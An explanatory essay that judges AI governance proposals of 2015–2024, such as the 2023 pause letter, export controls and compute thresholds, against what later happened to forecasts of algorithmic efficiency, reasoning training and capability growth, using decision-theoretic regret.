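# How AI governance proposals of 2015–2024 fared when the forecasts behind them proved wrong

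## How can a past AI policy proposal be judged by what happened later?

AI governance is the laws, norms, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI. Between 2015 and 2024, and most urgently after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, campaigners, companies and governments proposed ways to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems, monitor them, or restrict who could have them. A few of these proposals became law. Every proposal relied on a forecast of how AI would advance, such as that ever larger computing projects would keep producing better systems, or that dangerous systems were only a few years away. By December 2026, enough has happened to compare those forecasts with events.

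*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) uses the term "predict-then-act" for policymaking that settles on a forecast and then chooses a policy to suit it. Under deep uncertainty, this approach can end in deadlock if policymakers cannot agree on the forecast. Even if they agree, they may commit themselves to a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

### How AI models gain their abilities

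A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a computer sets the weights by running billions or trillions of examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers.

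Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip performing a million billion operations every second would need more than 600 years to do this. OpenAI linked thousands of chips into a cluster and finished in 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs of that size each month.

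Training compute figures are often estimates because many developers publish too little for a direct calculation. When Epoch AI has to infer training compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The usual count also covers only the final training run, so a law that counts FLOP this way leaves out the compute used in earlier experiments. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop it when experiments are included.

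Regulators took an interest in compute because chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that inspectors can detect large clusters, sellers can refuse to supply them, anyone can count operations, and only a handful of firms make the crucial parts. Data, algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are easy to copy. The argument works as long as training compute remains a good guide to what a model can do, but several developments make it a less reliable one.

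Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, and it rises as researchers find better methods and data. If it tripled every year, a developer could match a 10²⁵-FLOP model two years later with about 10²⁴ FLOP. A legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then cover the original model but miss the equally capable later one.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have trained models to a high level with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because the method needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot advance the frontier by itself. But it spreads capability quickly, even when the stronger model's owner keeps the weights secret.

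Inference is the use of a model after training. With inference scaling, developers let the model use more compute on each answer, typically by working through a long chain of intermediate steps. The gains have been largest in mathematics, software and science. A rule based only on training operations leaves out the compute used for each answer.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Their developers cannot recall them, users can easily remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what happens on a private machine.

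### The proposals

The literature review *Advanced AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists dozens of schemes, from corporate audits to world treaties. Those that bear on forecasts of AI progress belong to eight families:

- In February 2019 OpenAI tried staged release with its text generator GPT-2, publishing a small version first and larger ones over the following months, for fear of misuse.
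- On 7 October 2022 the US government imposed export controls that barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment for making them.
- In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, the signatories called on all laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.
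- A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ceiling on training compute, which governments would lower as algorithms improved.
- Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring: chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, inspectors would check a sample of chips for forbidden training runs, and governments would track chips through the supply chain.
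- Also in 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, and Brad Smith of Microsoft, put forward licensing, under which developers would need permission for the most powerful models or for the compute behind them.
- In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a capability-triggered commitment, a promise to add safeguards once its models could do certain dangerous things.
- On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which obliged US developers to report training runs above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union followed in 2024 with a line at 10²⁵ in its AI Act.

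Every family of proposals on this list except staged release has a landmark text published between October 2022 and October 2023. Most gains over the previous decade had come from larger training runs, and the big advances in inference scaling were still to come. People with very different aims were extrapolating from the same trend, so one surprise could undermine several of their proposals at once, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

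### Regret

To compare proposals across futures that nobody could predict, decision theorists use a quantity known as regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, trace it to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. In the terms of AI policy:

R(policy, trajectory) = best achievable result on that trajectory − the policy's result on that trajectory

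A trajectory here is a course that AI development might take. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the policy was the best available choice for the trajectory that occurred.

In a hypothetical example, a government must decide whether to require safety tests for every model above some compute threshold. On a "concentrated" trajectory, only the largest training runs produce dangerous capabilities, while on a "diffuse" one, small developers reach the same capabilities cheaply through better algorithms and distillation. The numbers represent overall benefit to society, in arbitrary units.

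| | Concentrated trajectory | Diffuse trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | result 8, regret 0 | result 1, regret 2 |
| No rule | result 2, regret 6 | result 3, regret 0 |

The lowest result in the table is the 1 that the rule earns on the diffuse trajectory. That result is low mostly because of the trajectory, since even the better choice earns only 3 there. The larger mistake is to have no rule on the concentrated trajectory, where 6 units were available. Regret leaves out the part of a bad result that no available choice could have prevented. Anderson and Zachary give this as a main attraction of the measure, because a planner who looks only at worst results can base the whole decision on one disaster scenario in which the choice hardly matters. In the table, such a planner would reject the rule, while a planner who applies minimax regret, picking the option whose largest regret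 is smallest, would adopt it.

If p is the probability of the concentrated trajectory, the expected regret is 2(1 − p) with the rule and 6p without it. The rule therefore has the lower expected regret whenever p exceeds one quarter.

A policy can turn out badly even if adopting it was a sound decision. Suppose an official in 2023 had good reasons to put p at 60 per cent and adopted the rule, but AI then took the diffuse course. The rule burdened large developers, missed the dangerous small models, and left society 2 units worse off than it needed to be. The decision was still right on the evidence available at the time. An official who adopted the rule when the evidence supported only 10 per cent decided badly, even if AI then took the concentrated course and the rule turned out well. Regret measures only how a policy fared, so its proposers' reasoning has to be judged separately, by what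 they could have known.

### Four questions for each proposal

1. What forecast did it rest on? Occasionally the proposer wrote it down. Shavit stated that his monitoring system would be useful only if large-scale training remained necessary for the most advanced models. More often one has to read the forecast off the design. Whoever fixes a threshold at a set number of operations is assuming that danger will stay near that number for as long as the law stands.

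2. What happened? The answer has to concern the thing the forecast was about. A forecaster can be wrong about dates and right about direction, and some rules depend on only one of these.

3. What would the proposal have caught, missed, delayed or cost? A dangerous model or actor that a rule misses is a false negative, and a harmless one that it burdens is a false positive. Delay can count on either side, as time to prepare or as benefits forgone. Knowledge belongs in the account too. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) the main present task of AI governance is to help people identify and study risks, rather than to get every substantive rule right. A reporting duty that stopped no dangerous model could still have been worth having on that view, because before Executive Order 14110 only the companies knew the details of their largest training runs.

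4. Which variant would have done better? Suppose the government in the example could also have chosen a threshold that falls each year, with a result of 7 on the concentrated trajectory and 5 on the diffuse one. On the diffuse trajectory the regret of the fixed threshold then rises from 2 to 4, although nothing about the fixed threshold has changed. Regret depends on the menu of alternatives, which critics hold against it. It is therefore only fair to admit variants that somebody could have written at the time. A falling limit qualifies for 2023, since Yudkowsky proposed one that March. A special rule for reasoning models would not qualify for 2019.

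### Hindsight, harm and reaction

Anyone who answers these questions in 2026 knows what happened later, and that knowledge distorts judgment. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a historical episode ended, even those asked to answer as if they did not know, rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported a related effect, outcome bias, in which people thought worse of the same decision, made with the same information, when it had turned out badly.

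The best protection against hindsight is to go back to what people wrote before the event. The early documents on compute policy are fairly candid. Shavit described the future importance of large-scale training as "a topic of uncertainty and ongoing disagreement", and admitted that someone could copy an illegally trained model without detection and run it on consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues, writing in February 2024, listed algorithmic progress and dangerous low-compute models among the limits of their own approach. It is therefore fair to ask how well a compute rule would have worked after efficiency gains, but it would be hindsight to fault its drafters for failing to predict the month in which reasoning models arrived.

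Harm is harder to judge because there is no agreed way to measure it. In climate policy, by comparison, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 versions of the models that link the economy to the climate, derived the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every version. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon produced roughly four times the regret of emitting the same amount too little. They could quantify that asymmetry because their field has equations, though disputed, that convert warming into lost welfare. AI policy has nothing comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats scams, fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and how severe they are is limited. The evidence on possible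 future dangers consists largely of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A historian can usually establish only which models a rule would have covered, whom it would have delayed and by how many months, and who would have escaped it.

Calculating regret from those findings requires a value judgment. If a licensing rule would have delayed a useful model by six months and prevented one serious cyberattack, its value depends on how much weight each effect gets. Someone who counts each month of delay as a loss of 1 and the attack as a loss of 10 would find the rule better by 4, so not adopting it carries a regret of 4. Someone who counts the attack as a loss of only 3 would find the rule worse by 3, so adopting it carries a regret of 3. More data would not settle this disagreement, because both people already agree on the facts, but stating their weights would show them where they disagree.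 *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) therefore recommends making such weights public so that others can contest them.

History offers some support both for acting early and for waiting. *Advanced AI governance* cites a review of nearly 100 environmental cases, which found that false positives were rare but that fear of them had often stalled action. It also lists technologies, including weather modification and deep seabed mining, that drew lawmakers' attention long before they had much practical importance.

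The last and most fundamental difficulty is that the definition of regret assumes AI would have developed in the same way whatever governments did. Anderson and Zachary state this assumption in their own analysis, but concede that some decisions make the futures in which they turn out well more likely. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts predicting the weather, which the forecast does not affect, with competing in a stock market, where other traders respond. AI development is much more like the market, because companies can train models just below a regulatory threshold and governments can answer export controls with controls of their own.

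Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, worked out what this does to the measure. They study a player who chooses an action round after round against an opponent who adapts. Ordinary regret sets the player's losses beside those of some other action, but keeps the opponent's moves as they were, even though those moves were responses to what the player actually did. A player can therefore achieve low regret by provoking responses that ruin every alternative equally. Their replacement, policy regret, lets the opponent react afresh:

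policy regret = loss suffered − loss under the best alternative, with the opponent reacting to that alternative

They also prove that no strategy can keep policy regret low against every opponent with an unlimited memory. Such an opponent could look only at the first move and, if it was the wrong one, inflict a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. Ordinary regret would be zero, since by then all actions are equally bad, but policy regret would grow with each round. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is somewhat similar. Once people have copied the files, an analyst who compares only the policies still open will see little difference between them and will overlook the release itself. If the opponent remembers only the last few rounds, the player can do better by keeping to one action until the reactions settle and then judging it.

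For the proposals of 2015 to 2024, it is possible to observe what happened with a policy or without it, but never both. The United States adopted export controls, so nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Some commentators argued that the controls hastened China's drive for its own chips, while others replied that the drive was under way well before October 2022. How much one should regret the controls depends heavily on who is right. The proposed pause never took place, so any account of what laboratories would have done during it is conjecture.

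One workable way to estimate what a proposal would have done is to hold fixed the things it was unlikely to change, such as how much compute a given capability takes with known methods, and to count people's reactions as part of the policy's effect. These estimates are more reliable for small interventions than for large ones. A requirement to report training runs would have left most developers doing roughly what they did anyway, but a worldwide cap on training compute would have changed what they worked on. It would quite possibly also have changed the pace of algorithmic progress, because laboratories that couldn't buy more compute would have had a strong reason to use what they had more efficiently.

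## What did forecasters expect of AI, and what happened?

Most of the people who proposed AI rules in 2023 left their forecasts implicit, but a contest held a few months earlier shows what informed people expected. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for probabilities on questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The participants were either experts in one of these fields or superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

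Four of the settled questions concerned AI test results. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
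| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of a 10 per cent chance is not mistaken merely because the event happens, but four such surprises look worse. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur. They were far from independent, since each depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so the AI errors did not come from a general habit of underrating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

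Domain experts gave better odds on the AI outcomes, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the mechanical rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute points out that the questions favoured such rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

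This is somewhat reassuring for people who made proposals in 2023, since they were mostly extending a trend themselves. But they had to choose which trend to extend, and many chose training compute. The tournament also doesn't help anyone decide whose fears to act on, because participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various long-run catastrophes were.

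### How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Drafters of a rule based on training compute have to guess how quickly other developers will reach the same capability with less compute. In 2024 the usual answer was that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, was the source of that figure. It fitted statistical models to the results of 231 language models, using data up to 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved every 8 months, a fall of about 2.8× a year. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months (5.3× to 1.8× a year).

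Performance here means how accurately a model predicts text after pre-training, the main stage of training. The study excludes gains from later refinement. It attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to more compute and data, and the rest to new algorithms. A reader in 2024 had decent grounds for treating compute as the main source of improvement.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also arrived at about 3× a year, but for the compute used to answer questions rather than to train models. From the prices companies charged for running models between April 2024 and October 2025, they calculated the cost of achieving a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. That cost fell by 5× to 10× a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. To remove those causes, they looked only at open-weight models, which tend to sell near cost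 because any company can host them, and then divided by the decline in hardware prices. The remaining 3× is at best indirect evidence about training, and its agreement with the 8-month halving time is partly luck.

A much higher estimate appeared on 24 December 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The method is simple:

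1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 40 on an index that averages ten benchmarks.
2. Find the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.
3. Draw a line through those models, with time on one axis and the logarithm of training compute on the other. The slope is the yearly fall.
4. Repeat for other levels and combine the slopes.

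Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average was about 60× a year and the median was 16×. For example, the smaller model in the Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used roughly a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier and outperformed it, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40× over a full year. Catch-up progress is much faster than 3× partly because it includes refinement after pre-training and gains from distillation.

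Critics have raised several objections to the 60× figure. Each line is based on at most eight models, and the slopes range from about 2× a year at one capability level to about 30,000× at another. Developers tune newer models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so a small new model may look more capable than it is. The calculation also omits the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, and a line that starts from such a model will fall too steeply. Removing both had less effect than the critic who raised this objection expected, lowering the average to 44× and leaving the median at 16×.

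Despite their argument, the two sides made fairly similar forecasts. The MIRI analysis gave an overall expectation of 20× for the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. When asked to forecast the same quantity, the critic who had raised the point about Llama and Grok gave a figure equivalent to about 13×, but warned that it would overstate real progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, reviews the literature and acknowledges its weakness. The estimates' error bars range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho, who also wrote this review, concedes that one of his own published growth rates could be as much as nine times too high if a critic's correction is right. His best guess, including all forms of training, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×.

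The last column shows how long each rate takes to produce a tenfold fall, which makes it easier to see how much these differences matter.

| What falls | Evidence from | Yearly fall | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a given accuracy in predicting text | up to 2023 | 2.8× | 27 months |
| Compute for answering benchmark questions at a given score | 2024–2025 | 3× | 25 months |
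| Training compute to match a benchmark score already reached | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 7 to 10 months |
| All training compute, best guess of early 2026 | mixed | 10× (2× to 50×) | 12 months (7 to 40) |

If a legislature expected the outcome in the first row but got the one in the last row, its threshold would be out of date in less than half the time it had planned for.

### Where the efficiency comes from

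A tenfold gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models' design has changed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, is recognisably the same kind of network, though at that rate the gain between them should have been about a millionfold. Ho's review offers two explanations, with different consequences for who can catch up.

The first is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public training datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives about 44× over the period, or 1.9× a year. All the runs were tiny by frontier standards,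 about a millionth the size of a 10²⁵-FLOP run, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

Scale is the other explanation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM that it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating from such results, the paper attributes close to 90 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more at larger scale. Progress for small models was correspondingly slow. The paper's weak point is that it extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸. Still, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found gains of only about 1.6× a year when he held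 data and model size fixed, which supports the same explanation.

If scale explains most of the gain, a developer with a small cluster gains much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and compute remains a barrier. If data explains most of it, the barrier is lower, because developers can copy data, and a leading model's outputs are excellent data. Ho thinks both explanations are partly right but is not convinced that either accounts for the measured rates.

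### The gain from reasoning training

The gain from reasoning training was harder to anticipate than efficiency gains, which were a known trend that people misjudged. In reasoning training, developers refine a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers. This also teaches the model to make good use of inference scaling.

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first prominent result of further training with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compared it with GPT-4o, the ordinary model OpenAI probably built it on. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used, but the extra training probably took less than a tenth as much as GPT-4o's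 pre-training. Using the same amount for more pre-training would barely have improved performance. DeepSeek obtained a similar result with R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as training the base model.

Under a law that adds up training operations, a jump in ability like o1's counts as an increase in compute of under 10 per cent. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, so it was reasonable then to treat the total as a guide to ability, but the forecast that this share would stay high proved wrong.

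Gains from scaling up reasoning training this quickly cannot continue indefinitely. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so if it started at a tenth of pre-training compute, it could catch up within half a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget. *METR time horizons now 10x year* applies this reasoning to a measure kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It grew about 3× a year before 2024 and about 10× a year afterwards, and the post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

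### The largest budgets and those who follow

Nearly all compute governance, including Shavit's monitoring scheme, relied on the forecast that the most capable models would come from developers with enormous amounts of compute. That forecast has held up well. In 2025 Epoch AI still expected new capabilities to appear first where compute spending was highest, though it also listed ways in which FLOP counts were becoming less meaningful. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. In November 2026 these two companies had the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

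The forecast about individual training runs was less accurate than the one about total spending. Pre-training compute at the frontier had been growing by four to five times a year, and people who wrote about future runs in 2023 generally assumed that each generation would be bigger than the last. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had focused on refining a smaller model, and forecasts that growth would resume with GPT-6.

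Another forecast was that others would soon have what the leaders had, and open-weight models offer a test of it. Gundlach and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the lag of these models behind the frontier at a few months. The latest evidence comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have gained 13.3 points a year since reasoning models arrived, against 16.6 for the overall frontier. At those rates, the lag grows by about 2.4 months a year, so a lag of three months at the start of 2025 would have become seven or eight by late 2026. This is a rough estimate, and the uncertainty in the open-weight rate alone allows the lag to grow by anything from about one to four months a year. But open-weight models do seem to be keeping up without closing the gap. For a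 dangerous capability, the lag itself may be the relevant fact, since an open-weight model can't be recalled after release, even if it arrives eight months late.

### The acceleration of 2026

The index in these comparisons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was an answer to a practical problem: models outgrow benchmarks within months, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

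score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, and two models that never sat the same test become comparable through models that sat both. On this scale the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and the paper's naive extension of that trend runs to October 2028.

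The public version of the index uses larger numbers, with GPT-4o at 127 and o3, a successor to o1, at 149. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, and by mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. High scores somewhat overstate practical usefulness. When Epoch AI tried those top two models on real tasks from its own work, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

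Progress on the index roughly doubled in speed during 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and linked it to reasoning models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that researchers choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so several measures can speed up at the same time because of how people build the tests. The agreement between the measures is therefore weaker evidence that capabilities accelerated than it appears.

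A measure that does not depend on test questions became available on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. To measure it, researchers show a model text that it has not seen and ask how much probability it gave to each next piece of the text:

loss = −(average of log p), where p is the probability given to the piece that actually came next

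On a test of predicting OpenAI's own code, where a perfect score is zero, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since scored below 0.8.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published models for METR. They fitted two straight lines and estimated the breakpoint from the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

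People who said in 2024 and 2025 that pre-training had stalled were largely right about OpenAI, but wrong if they expected the stall to last or to hold back capability in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from refinement after pre-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The clearest example is in Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, where o3 scores 22 index points above GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new data as the first solid confirmation from a closed laboratory that pre-training still yields gains.

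It is less clear why the loss began to fall so fast. One possibility is that AI systems are now doing much of the research, so each improvement could speed up the next. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated research all at once. In that case, the curve should flatten again once the backlog is used up. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, which is too short to tell which explanation is right. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. One way this could happen is if recent models train on more code. Ivanov's results count against that, at least for open-weight models, where it made little difference whether he measured loss on code or on other text.

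There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. On 5 November METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the most likely reason for most of the change was that AI was helping with research. Globaia's summary of the assessment stresses that this is a subjective estimate about one laboratory, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that each company's rate of improvement has doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training, and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps when it did the same on a large scale. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration repeated OpenAI's earlier one, and AI's help with research isn't needed to explain it. METR's explanation has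 more direct evidence behind it, but outsiders can't inspect most of that evidence.

Loss is itself an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that the curve takes no account of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated the size of this omission by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with equally good pre-training, later ones still gained 6.9 index points a year, 52 per cent of the open-weight trend. Someone tracking only pre-training would therefore have missed about half of the progress. If that is roughly true of closed models too, the forecasters who relied on pre-training compute were following a real cause of progress but missing another of similar size.

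The errors do not all run in one direction, though on capability itself they mostly do.

| Forecast | What happened by late 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold standard reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Four AI test outcomes: 9.7% and 24.6% on average | All four occurred | Too slow |
| Compute for a given capability falls about 3× a year | Catch-up since 2023 probably nearer 10×, with a range of 2× to 50× | Probably too slow |
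| Pre-training compute remains a good guide to ability | Reasoning training brought large gains for under a tenth more compute | Missed a second source of progress |
| Each frontier training run exceeds the last | GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, while total compute spending kept rising | Too high for 2025 |
| Pre-training has stopped yielding gains | True of OpenAI for about two years; loss then fell seven times faster from February 2026 | Too slow |
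| The largest compute budgets produce the most capable models | Still the case | Held |
| Open-weight models follow within months | They still follow, with a lag that seems to be growing slightly | Roughly held |
| The capabilities index keeps its 2025 trend until October 2028 | Not yet due | Open |

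## What would a six-month pause in 2023 have changed?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked that the pause include every major developer and that outsiders be able to verify it. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

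Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The signatories had different fears, and the letter lists propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control over civilisation. Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, objected that these dangers need very different responses. He thought the signatories had combined them on purpose, because a pause in training was the only step readily available against both kinds of danger.

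Asking for a pause in March 2023 rather than later implied a forecast that developers were about to train something they should not train yet, and another that six months of safety work would achieve at least as much then as later.

### The training runs it would have stopped

The proposed pause was narrow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), it covered training models "larger than GPT-4" but not other research or products already on the market. In March 2023, "larger" and "more powerful" meant nearly the same thing. The difference became significant only with the reasoning models of late 2024, a year after a six-month pause would have ended.

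OpenAI was the obvious target of the pause, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that it was not training a successor to GPT-4. In May he told a US Senate committee that the company had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. If that was accurate, OpenAI already planned to do the main thing the signatories wanted from it, which was to hold off training a more powerful model for six months.

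A pause from March to September 2023 on training models larger than GPT-4 would clearly have stopped only one publicly known model, Google's Gemini. Google announced in May that Gemini was still in training, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Inflection-2 and Claude 3 Opus took less compute than GPT-4, and its estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is too close to GPT-4's to tell which took more. Developers may also have started other large runs that never became products.

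Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024. A six-month delay would have moved the release to August, when people could already use several models of similar or greater ability. The public would have gone without a competitor to GPT-4 for half a year, but would not have missed a new level of capability. The pause would also have stopped a training run at a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, the reverse of some critics' common objection that it would make OpenAI lose its lead.

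Mowshowitz did not know whether OpenAI had begun training GPT-5, but he expected a pause to have very little direct effect. Labs could still collect data, refine GPT-4, improve their methods and connect models to other software, so a successor trained six months late would benefit from almost six months of additional progress.

### How much of the delay would last?

The growth rates of the time give a rough estimate of the delay for a developer that did postpone a run. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability was falling about 2.8-fold. Over six months, available compute would grow about 2.1-fold and the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.7, so a run that would have taken 95 days in March would take about 27 days in September. The developer would start 183 days late but finish about 115 days late,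 recovering more than a third of the delay. This assumes that chips kept arriving and research continued, which the proposal allowed.

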